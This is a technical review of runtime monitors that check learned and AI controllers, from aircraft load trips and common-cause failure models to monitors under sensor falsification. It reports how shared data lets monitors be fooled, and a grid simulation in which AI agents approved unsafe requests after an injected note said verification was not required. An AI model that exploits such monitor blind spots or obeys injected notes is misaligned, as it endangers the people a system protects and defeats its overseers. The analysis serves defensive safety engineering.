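The most ambitious version is called "fly-by-feel". ASME's *Building a Plane that Flies by Feel* describes work at Stanford University, where Fu-Kuo Chang's group embeds networks of piezoelectric sensors in composite wings. In wind-tunnel tests, the group is learning to work out airspeed and angle of attack from the signals. It ultimately wants to combine the sensors into a "nervous system" that reshapes small sections of the wing during flight. The stated aims are better performance and lower energy costs, so any safety benefit would be a by-product.

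### When one gauge does both jobs

If a gauge feeds both the control law and the safety check, a single fault can corrupt both. Suppose the moment limit on an aileron is 10,000 inch-pounds and somebody enters the wrong calibration, so that both of its gauges read 30 per cent low. Because the two readings match, the F/A-18's software would average them and continue. The controller would then let the true moment rise to about 14,300 inch-pounds, at which the gauges read 10,000. A monitor that used the same readings would not trip.

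If the gauges served only as a check, the same calibration error would still raise the load at which the monitor tripped, but it would not change any command. The aileron would be overloaded only if the controller also issued a bad command. When the gauges feed the control law, the error can cause the overload by itself. A steep load term adds to the risk because it is meant to let the ailerons work close to the limit.

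The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission allows a plant's control and protection systems to share a component only if, when that component fails, what remains still meets every requirement for reliability, redundancy and independence. An aileron with two gauges that both feed the control law would not pass such a test, because if one failed, the protection would depend on a single gauge that the controller also uses.

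A gauge failure becomes more dangerous if designers use load feedback to save weight, which Miller and Goodrick list among its main benefits. The patent *Control system incorporating structural feedback* describes a system that uses strain gauges in a wing's upper skin to adjust the control surfaces, so that designers can build the wing mainly for strength and worry less about stiffness. This is a reasonable trade for fuel economy, but it uses up margin that would otherwise protect the aircraft when a gauge fails. In some designs there may be no safe way to switch the feedback off. Grauer, Reich and colleagues (2023) describe how active feedback control let NASA's X-56A fly beyond the speed at which flutter sets in. A cut-off could not have done that, and switching off the controller at those speeds would be dangerous.

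One compromise is to fit separate gauges for control and for checking. In the calibration example, a checking gauge with its own correct calibration would read 14,300 inch-pounds and trip the monitor. The monitor's limit would have to be somewhat higher than the controller's, or every small overshoot would disengage the control law. On the F/A-18, both gauges on each aileron fed the control law, and giving one to the monitor would have left the controller with no second reading to compare with the first. Separating the two functions therefore requires at least three gauges per aileron, and preferably four.

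Even then the two sets share a good deal. They may sit on the same piece of metal and warm up together. If the same technicians calibrate both sets with the same test loads, one mistake could affect both. The NRC warns that shared networks, controllers and power supplies can reduce the independence of digital systems, and designers may be tempted to share all three in a small instrumentation bay.

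Both sets of gauges would also measure the same quantity in the same place. The load term covered only the aileron hinge moments, but the controller relies more on the tail and flaps when it reduces the load on the ailerons. A controller could keep the ailerons safe while overloading another part, and extra gauges on the ailerons would not reveal it. Frost and colleagues monitored 17 points across the wings and tail of a simulated airliner, which deals with much of this problem, although each added point makes the calculation more complex. Checking those points separately from the controller would require a second gauge at each one.

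## The view that separate channels still fail together

The safety gained from a second gauge with its own power supply and processor depends on how often both gauges miss the same dangerous load. If each misses one in 1,000, the chance that both miss the same load is one in a million only if their misses are statistically independent. Critics of redundancy say that multiplying the two rates can understate the risk by a factor of a hundred or more, though they don't usually say that a second gauge is useless.

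### The beta factor

The simplest correction assumes that a share β of each channel's failures comes from causes that affect both channels at once, such as overheating. *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems*, by the safety consultancy exida, gives the formula λcc = βλ, where λ is one channel's failure rate and λcc is the rate of failures that affect both. The same formula applies to failures per demand, where a demand is an occasion on which the channel has to act.

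Suppose that each channel fails once in 1,000 demands and β is 5 per cent. The probability that both fail is then about

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.00005

or 5 in 100,000, which is about fifty times the multiplied figure. Nearly all of it comes from the first term, the shared causes. If the engineer makes each channel ten times more reliable and β stays the same, the pair becomes only about ten times more reliable, not a hundred. Adding a third gauge helps even less, because the model assumes that a common cause disables every component in the group, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a software manual, explains.

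According to exida, the international safety standard IEC 61508 puts β between 0.5 and 5 per cent for programmable electronics and between 1 and 10 per cent for field equipment, which includes sensors. Engineers choose a value by scoring the design against a checklist. One such checklist, *Scoring Criteria for BETAPLUS Common Cause Model*, gives up to 85 points in one of its columns for putting the channels on separate circuit boards and 95 for putting them in separate rooms or buildings. Pairing an electronic channel with a mechanical or pneumatic one earns up to 100 points, compared with 70 for pairing a processor with hardwired electronics. These scores depend heavily on judgement, so the difference between a β of 4 per cent and one of 5 per cent means little.

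The beta factor suits two similar gauges on one arm. It is less suitable for a gauge and a neural network, which fail at different rates and often for different reasons. It also doesn't explain why channels with nothing obvious in common would fail together.

### Why separately written programs fail on the same demands

A program with a bug fails every time it meets the same demand in the same circumstances. It still has a failure probability because, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity*, the randomness comes from the demands. Nobody can predict which demand will come next, so nobody can predict when the program will meet one that it gets wrong.

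Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, consider all the programs that a population of programmers might write from one specification. They define θ(x) as the proportion of those programs that fail on demand x. Now pick two programs at random, written by people who have never met. On demand x each fails with probability θ(x), and because the two were picked separately, both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all demands, weighted by how often each occurs, gives

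P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E means the average over demands and Var(θ), the variance, measures how much θ differs from one demand to another. The term (E[θ])² is what multiplication gives. A variance can't be negative, so multiplication underestimates the risk unless every demand is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee think this is unlikely in most applications.

Suppose that θ is 0.1 on 1 per cent of demands and zero on the rest. The average program then fails once in 1,000 demands, and multiplying the failure rates of two programs gives one joint failure in a million. But both can fail only on the hard 1 per cent, so the true rate is 0.01 × 0.1², or one in 10,000, which is 100 times higher. Even though neither programmer saw the other's code, a failure in one program means that the demand is a hard one, so the chance that the other also fails rises from one in 1,000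 to one in 10.

Eckhardt and Lee extend the result to systems that run several versions and take the majority's answer. They had no data on how difficulty varies, so they chose a distribution that seemed reasonable, in which the average program failed twice in 10,000 demands. Getting the system's failure probability below one in a billion would take five versions if failures were independent, but it took seventeen with the varying difficulty. If more than half of all programs fail on some demand, adding versions makes the system more likely to fail on it, because the majority tends to be wrong.

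This result applies when both programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the two teams use different methods, so each method has its own difficulty function:

P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same demands tend to be hard for both methods and negative if demands that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* states that the aim of forcing teams to work differently is to exploit such differences. If method B in the example also had trouble with 1 per cent of demands, but never the same ones as method A, the two programs would never fail together, which is better than independence, at least in theory.

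Littlewood and Miller's version fits a gauge and a network best, because the two methods are about as different as methods can be. An unusual pilot command in calm air may cause the network to make an error, but it poses no difficulty for the gauge. High angles of attack could be hard for both, because turbulent air shakes the aileron there and the network's training data may include few examples of such flight. The covariance could therefore be positive or negative, and measuring it would require many more failures than a safe machine produces.

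Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming failures are independent at the reliability life-critical software needs. Aviation regulators typically look for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and a billion hours of testing would take one machine more than 100,000 years.

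### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Experiments can still test independence in less reliable programs. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random test cases and compared each program's 241 outputs with those of a reference program that had already been tested several million times.

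Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 per cent of tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 127 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the programs' limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of them. In the two cases they describe in detail, Knight and Leveson blame gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and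 numerical analysis. They don't blame the specification, which a previous experiment had helped to debug.

Advocates of N-version programming, which runs several versions of a program and takes a vote, objected to the result. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several former students argued that the programs came from a casual classroom process and that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. They cited their own experiment with six programs, which found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 discovered before acceptance.

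In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same demand. They found no evidence that the UCLA team had tested for this. They also noted that two of the five faults found by testing after acceptance were identical, a larger share than among the faults found earlier. This hints that ordinary testing tends to leave shared faults behind. They also cited *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which reports a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs that also rejected independence. One of the critics, John Kelly, was on that team.

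The reply is convincing about independence, but Knight and Leveson claimed to have tested only that, and only for one problem. Their result doesn't settle how much redundancy helps. By 2012, Airbus flight controls had used diverse software for many years, apparently without a critical failure in the parts that used it.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. More than half of these then made no mistakes on a million further tests. But two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 that independence predicts. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the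 smallest circle that contains them. (For a long, thin triangle the two can be very different.)

Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages. Among pairs of programs that were written in different languages and both failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same tests. Changing the language or the vendor is the easiest way to add diversity, but here it often didn't prevent shared mistakes.

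Voting helped on average. Single programs failed an average of 387 times in the million tests, and groups of three failed an average of 131 times. However, much of the improvement came from one program that failed 10,469 times, because the other two members of its group could usually outvote it. Without that program, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Nearly a third of the groups still failed, on about 416 tests each, which suggests that in most of those groups at least two programs made the same mistake.

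All the programs in these experiments did the same job. A load trip's job is different from the controller's and much simpler, so the experiments can't show how often the two would fail together. They do show that different authors and separate code are not enough to justify multiplying the failure probabilities.

### A channel simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplying probabilities is legitimate. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The secondary system is hardwired and simple enough that its design might have no faults.

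For a channel like this, they ask how likely it is to be imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Let pA be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. The argument takes three steps:

- The system is safe if A works or if B is perfect, so it can fail only when A fails and B is imperfect.
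- Assume the worst about an imperfect B, that it fails every time A does.
- B's perfection is a property of its design and doesn't change from one demand to the next. Once pA and pB are known, A's failure on a particular demand therefore says nothing about whether B is perfect.

It follows that

P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB

Hard demands no longer invalidate the multiplication, because they can make A fail but can't put a fault into a perfect B. But an assessor has to estimate pB, and Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody has experience of doing this. If a test reveals a fault in B, the claim that B is perfect is false and the whole channel has to be replaced.

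In practice nobody knows pA and pB exactly, and bad news about one can cast doubt on the other. If A fails in testing because the engineers misunderstood the requirements, the assessor should worry about B as well. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C, the probability of a fault common to both channels, and assume that both then fail:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for pA and 10⁻² for pB. Multiplying pA by pB gives 10⁻⁵, and adding C brings the total to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Better testing and formal proof might bring the product down to 10⁻⁸, but C would keep the total just over 10⁻⁵, so the shared causes that worry the critics also limit this argument.

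They also describe a way to avoid estimating C, which is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Someone who is 95 per cent sure that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 per cent sure that pB is too can be 85 per cent sure that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. That leaves a 15 per cent chance that the claim is wrong, perhaps by a lot. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, extend the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose chance of failure is so small that it makes no practical difference.

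### Whether a strain-limit trip qualifies

The trip's logic could well qualify, because an amplifier, a comparator and a relay have few enough parts that an engineer can examine everything they might do. The gauge and the limit are harder to examine this completely.

Littlewood and Rushby leave out hardware faults on the grounds that these are better understood than design faults, small by comparison and easy to add. Leaving them out is harder to justify when the sensor is a thin foil gauge glued to a vibrating arm. If the glue fails, the gauge may read almost nothing under a heavy load, so the trip never fires. If h is the probability that the gauge is silently faulty when needed, the bound becomes pA × (pB + h), provided that gauge faults don't tend to coincide with the controller's.

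Suppose a gauge fails silently once in ten years and technicians test it once a year (both figures are invented). A failure then goes unnoticed for six months on average, so h is about 0.05, five times the suggested pB. With daily tests, h falls to about 0.0001 and hardly matters. But the test has to put a load on the arm, because checking only the wiring would miss the loose glue.

Daily tests can't fix a badly chosen limit. Littlewood and Rushby say the property a monitor checks shouldn't be called "perfect", because it is only a proxy for the real danger and a better one in some situations than in others. In their example, the monitor on a stalled airliner classified the aircraft's rapid rolling as faulty data and blanked the pilots' displays.

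Load is only a rough proxy for danger. Let f be the share of the controller's dangerous failures that overload the arm. The trip can't prevent the rest, so the probability of a dangerous failure is at least (1 − f) × pA. If f is one half, even a flawless trip only halves the risk. The product bound may still hold for overloads of the arm, but it would be badly wrong for the whole aircraft.

pA is also hard to estimate for a learned controller. Littlewood and Rushby think random testing can support values down to about 10⁻⁴ if the tests match the demands the system will meet in service. Nobody can be sure of that match for a network that may meet conditions unlike any in its training, and a network that keeps learning in flight is no longer the one the engineers tested. A cautious assessor could set pA to 1, but the bound would then be pB + h, which gives the controller no credit for reliability.

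Lowering the limit would catch more bad commands, but it would also cause more needless trips. When a monitor supervises a controller in continuous operation, the monitor alone causes these trips. Littlewood and Rushby say that either a needless trip must do little harm or the probability that the monitor has a flaw that could cause one must be very low, perhaps one in a million. A needless trip does less harm where a proven backup can take over.

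### What the gauge and the controller share

For monitors, Littlewood and Rushby add a separate term for failures of anything that the monitor shares with the system it watches. A gauge and a learned controller on one machine commonly share six things:

- Power. The output of a strain bridge is proportional to its supply voltage. If the supply drops from five volts to four, the gauge may read a fifth too low, unless the converter corrects for the change. The same drop could upset the network's processor.
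- The clock, which sets when the converter takes a reading and when the network computes a command. If it stops, the last command may stay in force while the monitor goes on looking at the last reading. A timer meant to detect the freeze won't help if it counts the same clock's ticks.
- Converter firmware. Two converters on separate boards may still run the same manufacturer's code, and a bug that occasionally returns an old value would then affect both.
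- Calibration data. If the network trained on loads recorded by gauges that read low, it learned that heavy loads are light. A trip that uses the same calibration has the same error.
- The load model. Engineers may train the network in a simulator and use that simulator to choose the trip's limit. If it underestimates the load in sideways flight, the network may learn to fly that way and the trip may allow it.
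- Requirements. If the document given to both teams leaves out a situation, such as flying with a damaged flap, neither the network nor the trip may be ready for it.

Separate parts can prevent shared faults in power, clock and firmware, and designs score better on the BETAPLUS list for such separation. Calibration data, the load model and the requirements are information, so rewiring the whole machine would not correct mistakes in them. The trip's designers could measure an arm's strength without relying on the simulator by bending a spare arm on a test rig until it breaks.

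The controller and the trip must share some requirements because they belong to the same machine. Littlewood and Rushby recommend taking the monitored property from the safety case, the overall argument that the machine is safe, instead of from the controller's detailed requirements. For the aileron, that might mean a limit on the load in the wing as well as in the arm. A mistake in the controller's requirements would then be less likely to affect the trip, though a mistake in the safety case could still cause both to fail.

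## The view that redundancy built for faults does not withstand manipulation

Critics who worry about manipulation say that extra sensors protect much less than they seem to, because the usual calculations assume that failures happen by chance. An engineer can estimate how often a gauge will come unglued from how often similar gauges have done so. That method doesn't work for deliberate falsification, because whoever falsifies the reading can study the machine and choose the moment. The manipulation may come from an intruder, as in attacks on industrial plants, or possibly from the learned controller itself.

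In the earlier example, two separately written programs failed together only once in 10,000 demands because hard demands were rare and arrived at random. An attacker who can identify the hard demands and send only those raises the rate to one in 100 without changing either program, and one who can rewrite both channels' readings can make both fail every time.

Engineers usually assume that a disturbance stays within known bounds or follows a probability distribution. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) explain in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* that an attack need not do either. They therefore assume that a corrupted sensor can report any number at any time, and limit only how many sensors are corrupt. Guarantees of this kind hold as long as no more than q sensors are corrupt, but q is hard to choose when the sensors share firmware, because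 whoever gets into one can probably get into all of them.

### One load and several gauges

Suppose four gauges measure the load on one arm and read 5, 5, 9 and 9 kilonewtons. If two of them may be corrupt, the load could be either 5 or 9 kilonewtons, and no computation on these four readings can determine which, though a fifth gauge would.

In general, the p − q honest gauges all report the true load, while at most q gauges can support a false one. The truth is certain to have more support only if p − q is greater than q, which means

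p ≥ 2q + 1

Tolerating one corrupt gauge takes three gauges. Tolerating two takes five, because an attacker can make the two false readings match. Random faults are easier to deal with because two broken gauges would probably show different wrong values, so two matching readings out of four would be good evidence of the true load.

Gauges never agree perfectly, even when none are corrupt. If fewer than half are corrupt, the median always lies within the range of the uncorrupted readings, whereas one corrupt gauge can move an average by any amount. The F/A-18 had only two gauges on each aileron, so the median of the gauges alone could not tolerate even one corrupt reading. The model that broke ties acts as a third vote only if nobody has falsified the sensors that feed it.

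Detecting a false reading takes fewer sensors than finding the true value. If the machine stops whenever its gauges disagree, it will catch a false reading as long as one gauge is still accurate, but a false reading from any one gauge can also stop it.

### 2q-sparse observability

Most machines have sensors that measure different things, and the laws of motion connect their readings. A position sensor read twice also gives a speed, for example. To count how many corrupt sensors such a machine can tolerate, researchers usually write

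x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t)

where x is the machine's state, u is the command and y is the list of sensor readings. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, B how commands affect it and C how the sensors respond to it. The falsification e is zero for an honest sensor and can be anything for a corrupt one.

A system is observable if its sensor readings over time are enough to work out its state. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, call a system s-sparse observable if it stays observable after any s sensors are removed. They prove that the state can be recovered despite q corrupt sensors if and only if the system is 2q-sparse observable.

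The number doubles for the same reason as before. Two different states can both explain the readings if each explanation blames a different set of q sensors. To rule this out, the two states have to produce different readings on more than 2q sensors. Fawzi and colleagues write the condition as

|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CAᵀ⁻¹z)| > 2q for every z ≠ 0

Here z is the difference between two states, T is the number of time steps, and supp gives the sensors whose readings differ at a given step. When all p sensors measure the same quantity, any difference appears in all their readings, so the condition reduces to p > 2q.

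Counting sensors can be misleading when they measure different things. In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) tested a drone with two position readings and two velocity readings for each horizontal direction. These four sensors are not enough to tolerate corruption of any one of them, because the system is not 2-sparse observable. Without the two position readings, the velocity readings show how the drone is moving but not where it is. If the two position readings differ by a constant ten metres, nothing else on the drone can show which is right.

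Tan and colleagues use a program that works out every state that fits the recent readings, instead of trying to find the one true state. It assumes that no more than a given number of sensors are corrupt. A filter then changes the command as little as possible while keeping the drone safe in all of those states. It kept a real drone inside its permitted area during a simulated sensor attack. Sometimes no command is safe in every plausible state, and the drone is then told to stop moving. They say it is hard to verify in advance that a safe command will exist.

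These results assume that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. Fawzi and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that taking over a sensor is slow compared with estimating the state. That seems fair for an intruder who has to break into each device separately, but less so for one who has reached a data bus that many sensors share.

### Trusted sensors

A monitor usually only has to determine whether the machine is on the safe side of a limit, not its whole state. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (October 2026) uses this to weaken the condition for runtime assurance. If the safety-relevant quantity is Hx, two states must produce different readings on more than 2q sensors only if they differ in Hx. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) had used a similar condition to show when a safe control law exists.

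For example, if one of the drone's four sensors is corrupt, its position may be impossible to determine, but its speed can always be worked out from any two of the sensors. A monitor could therefore tolerate one corrupt sensor if it enforced a speed limit, but not if it enforced a boundary.

The main example in the October work is a model of six mobile-phone cells in a ring, where each cell passes excess load to its neighbours. Six sensors depend on reports from phones, which an attacker might control. Two more are counters inside the network's own equipment, which phones cannot falsify. A monitor that must know the load in every cell can tolerate one corrupt sensor. If only one cell matters for safety, it can tolerate two, and if only the total load matters, it can tolerate three. But narrowing the question doesn't always help, because when the limit applied to three alternate cells, the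 monitor could again tolerate only one corrupt sensor.

Trusted sensors make a bigger difference. The general condition assumes that any sensor could be corrupt, but an operator often knows that some are out of an attacker's reach. If these trusted sensors determine the safety-relevant quantity by themselves, the monitor can ignore the others, even if all of them are corrupt. With three counters in the ring, trusting the counters raises the number of corrupt sensors the monitor can tolerate from two to six, which is all the phone-derived sensors.

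With only two counters, knowing that they could be trusted made no difference, and the number stayed at one. The benefit comes all at once, when the trusted sensors can do the whole job alone. Their positions also matter, and the best ones aren't obvious. Two counters in neighbouring cells worked better than two on opposite sides of the ring. That may not be true of other networks, so it makes sense to calculate the best positions for each one.

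A monitor with no trusted sensor judges programs by whether their reports agree with each other. In a simulation of such a monitor with five programs, a program that was simply wrong received a trust score of 0.02 out of 1. But when falsified measurements misled all five in a consistent way, no score fell below 0.48, even as the load reached 35 times its limit.

This research models mobile networks with linear equations, so applying it to structures is an inference. The inference is fairly direct for a limit on one arm, because the safety-relevant quantity is the load on that arm and one uncompromised gauge there measures it. The limit test would still work if the airspeed, attitude and position sensors were all corrupt, but the residual test would not, because its prediction depends on those sensors.

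But a trusted gauge can still break. A designer who worries about both faults and manipulation needs several trusted gauges, and a gauge isn't trusted if its readings travel over a bus that the suspect software can write to. For a whole wing, a few trusted gauges might be enough to calculate the loads at many other points, provided that the model of the wing is good. Even small errors in the model can matter. In the ring, an error of about 0.14 per cent in a model fitted to data made an exact test report that the system could tolerate three corrupt sensors, when it could tolerate only one. The fitted model made some hidden differences look barely visible, and the exact test counted them as visible. Engineers can avoid this by counting a difference as visible only if the readings differ by at least a set amount.

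### The trade-off between safety and needless intervention

When there are too few honest sensors, some of the states that fit the readings may be safe and others unsafe. The monitor then has to decide what to do without knowing which is true. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* compares several monitors in one simulated attack, with the safe limit set at 1:

- A monitor that picked one of the possible states, with the attacker able to influence the choice, never intervened. The true value left the safe range at step 16 and reached almost 53.
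- A monitor that intervened whenever the readings were ambiguous did so at step 5, and the true value never went above 0.23.
- A monitor that considered every possible state, and intervened when the worst of them crossed its threshold, waited until step 13. The true value peaked at 0.58.
- An ordinary least-squares estimate, which finds the best overall fit to the readings, also led to an intervention in time. It came at step 14, after a peak of 0.77.

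The last result is a reminder that a successful attack on one monitor may fail against another. Still, the third monitor is the only one of the four that keeps the system safe without stopping at every disagreement. Without noise, the true state is always among those it considers, so it can't miss a dangerous one. (It also has to allow for the time it spends collecting readings. A version that did not do so let the value leave the safe range.)

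However, an attacker who can push the system to the threshold can force the fallback whenever he likes. In the example with four gauges, a monitor with a limit of 8 kilonewtons has to trip even though the true load may be only 5 kilonewtons. Whether that is acceptable depends on the fallback.

Noise makes needless interventions more likely. Suppose the learned controller should be free to run while the safety-relevant quantity is at or below τ₀, and the monitor intervenes if any plausible value exceeds τ. The monitor can avoid needless interventions only if

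γ ≥ 2v / (τ − τ₀)

where v is the most noise that can build up over the readings the monitor uses. The margin γ measures how strongly a difference that matters for safety shows in the readings after the worst possible loss of 2q sensors. In the ring, γ was 0.913 in a test with τ at 0.30 and τ₀ at 0.20. Noise of 0.03 requires a γ of at least 0.6, so the controller can run undisturbed. Noise of 0.1 requires 2.0, so it can't. The third kind of monitor keeps the system safe in both cases, but in the second it may interrupt a controller that has done nothing wrong.

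### The power-grid experiment

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) reports a simulation from November 2026 that tested how much independent readings help when an attacker falsifies the usual ones. It modelled a local electricity network with 26 solar installations. Exporting more solar power raises the voltage, which must stay within 5 per cent of its nominal value. An AI agent, or any other program, asks to raise the export limits, and a gate approves or rejects each request before it takes effect. The simulator calculates the true voltage that each request would produce, so every decision can be checked against it.

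Xia deliberately made the 1,654 requests hard. About half would have been narrowly safe, and the rest would have narrowly broken the voltage limit.

The ordinary gate relied on the same data as the agent. It estimated the state of the network from telemetry, forecasts and records, used a physical model to predict the effect of the request, and ran statistical tests for bad data. When the data had not been tampered with, it approved 3 per cent of unsafe requests and rejected 3 per cent of safe ones. When the attacker controlled the telemetry from the solar installations, it approved 95 per cent of unsafe requests. The statistical tests rarely raised an alarm, because the network had few other sensors against which to check the solar telemetry.

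A second gate also used readings from four smart meters near the places where the voltage would rise most. The attacker could not alter these readings. The gate added the predicted rise to each meter's voltage and rejected the request if any total was over the limit. Otherwise, it applied a quarter or half of the request as a trial and checked that the voltages responded as predicted. Under the same attack, this gate approved 3.1 per cent of unsafe requests, and none that would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5 per cent.

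The meter check also rejected 22 per cent of safe requests when no data had been manipulated. That is a lot, but every rejected request was within 1 per cent of the limit, and Xia says that the check almost never rejects requests further from it. A simpler alternative, tightening the ordinary gate's limit by 1 per cent, was much worse. The gate then rejected every safe request and still approved 22 per cent of the unsafe ones under attack.

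With one meter, the gate approved 19 per cent of unsafe requests and rejected 11 per cent of safe ones. With sixteen, it approved 0.2 per cent of unsafe requests but rejected 37 per cent of safe ones, because each extra meter is another chance for a small measurement error to cross the limit.

How the gate used the readings mattered as much as where they came from. Asking the solar installations for a second reading hardly helped, because the attacker falsified that one too. A gate that used the meters only to check for disagreement with the estimate still let through 58 per cent of unsafe requests, because the attacker could keep the disagreement within the meters' normal error. The successful gate replaced the estimated voltages with the meter readings.

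Xia also tried merging the same four readings into the estimate. With both gates set to reject about the same share of safe requests, the merged version approved 32 per cent of unsafe requests and the separate check approved 8 per cent. (The second figure is higher than 3.1 per cent because this comparison allowed fewer false rejections.) The estimator weights each reading by its assumed accuracy, and it treated the false telemetry as about as accurate as the meters. The four meter readings typically moved the estimate only a sixth of the way back towards the true value.

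Setting the estimator to treat all the solar telemetry as unreliable brought the figure down to 10 per cent, close to that of the separate check. But this works only if someone knows beforehand which source to distrust. Merging worked better when the attacker controlled only a few installations, because the estimator could then use the many genuine readings that remained. A gauge on an aircraft might become less useful in the same way if software blends its readings with data from less trustworthy sensors before checking the load.

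Attacks designed against the independent gate were more successful, at first getting 87 per cent of unsafe requests through. The gate had independent voltages, but it still used the solar installations' own reports to predict how much those voltages would rise. Xia closed this gap by basing the prediction on the export limits set by the operator. After that, adapted attacks got 20 per cent of unsafe requests past the independent gate, compared with 78 per cent for the merged version. The attacker chose from a fixed set of attack types, so a more inventive attacker might do better.

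Even without an attacker, the independent gate approved some unsafe requests when the network's records were wrong. If the records listed a solar installation on the wrong one of the three electrical phases, the independent gate approved 12 per cent of unsafe requests, compared with 42 per cent for the ordinary gate. Although the meters were independent of the telemetry, their phase labels came from the same records, so the error affected them too.

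Xia then used three Claude models as the agent. Given access to the meters, they usually checked them without being told to, and none approved an unsafe request in full in the basic attacks. But when the data included a note that verification was not required, two of the three models approved unsafe requests. With the independent gate enforced outside the agent, none of 261 unsafe requests got through in the tests with falsified telemetry. In a later test, two of the models could call the gate themselves and did so in at least 93 per cent of episodes. Making the call compulsory did not reduce violations further, because nearly all the remaining ones were errors by the gate.

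This is good evidence that a check needs its own data, but weaker evidence about how well a strain gauge would protect an aircraft, because the simulation covers one network and does not account for the minutes it takes to get meter readings on demand.

### Interference with the sensor itself

Xia assumed that the meters could be trusted, but a real sensor can give a false reading even if nobody has touched its software. A strain gauge's measurement starts as a few thousandths of a volt, and outside interference can add to that voltage before the converter turns it into a number. The software then receives a false load reading that looks like any other. Encrypting the number or checking who sent it doesn't help, because it was already wrong.

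In *SoK*, a review of sensor vulnerabilities, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe cases in which sound, light or electromagnetic fields distorted sensors designed to measure something else. They find that neither feedback control nor combining several sensors is a complete defence. Feedback can make matters worse, because the controller introduces a real error when it corrects for a false one. This is another drawback of using a gauge's readings in the control law.

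Recent tests on robots suggest that the problem is common. In *GhostTac*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 15 touch sensors from eight manufacturers, including those in two robotic hands. They biased all of them without physical contact, making the measured force too high or too low. A robot that measures too little force may crush what it is holding, and one that measures too much may drop it. The result shows that manufacturers' ordinary protection against interference can't be taken for granted. It doesn't show how vulnerable an aircraft's gauges are, because these were laboratory tests by people who could study the same hardware beforehand, and touch sensors are built differently from strain gauges on a metal arm.

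A controller's code still can't change what a gauge measures, but this rules out less than it may seem to, because interference doesn't have to come through the code.

Designers have several defences, none of them complete:

- Shielding keeps interference out, and filters remove much of what gets in. Both add size or cost, and a filter can remove part of the real signal too. They are still useful when they only limit the distortion, because a monitor can treat a small, bounded distortion as extra noise. In the mobile-network model, the monitor could tolerate a slight distortion of all six phone-derived sensors at once.
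- A differential circuit measures the difference between two wires, so interference that affects both equally cancels out. A higher supply voltage also helps a strain gauge, because it strengthens the real signal while the interference stays the same. Too high a voltage heats the gauge and disturbs its reading.
- Different sensing principles make it harder to distort every sensor in the same way. An optical fibre grating could check a foil gauge on the same arm, for example, although the instrument that reads the grating is electronic. Several identical gauges offer less protection. Xiao and colleagues point out that interference carried by shared wiring can reach all of them.
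- A dummy circuit, built like the real one but unable to sense the load, shows interference by itself. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) notes that earlier defences for load cells and other simple sensors often used this method. Small differences between the real and dummy circuits can cause false alarms or missed attacks.

Small test inputs are another option. *Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Actuator Systems* (2022) describes a method by Zhang and Rasmussen in which the system secretly switches the sensor off for a moment and checks whether the reading still changes. This should suit a strain bridge, whose output depends on its supply voltage. With the supply off, an untampered channel should read close to zero whatever the load, so any substantial signal must come from somewhere else. The timing has to be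 unpredictable, or an attacker could pause the interference during each test. The tests also have to be short, because the monitor can't measure the load while the gauge is off.

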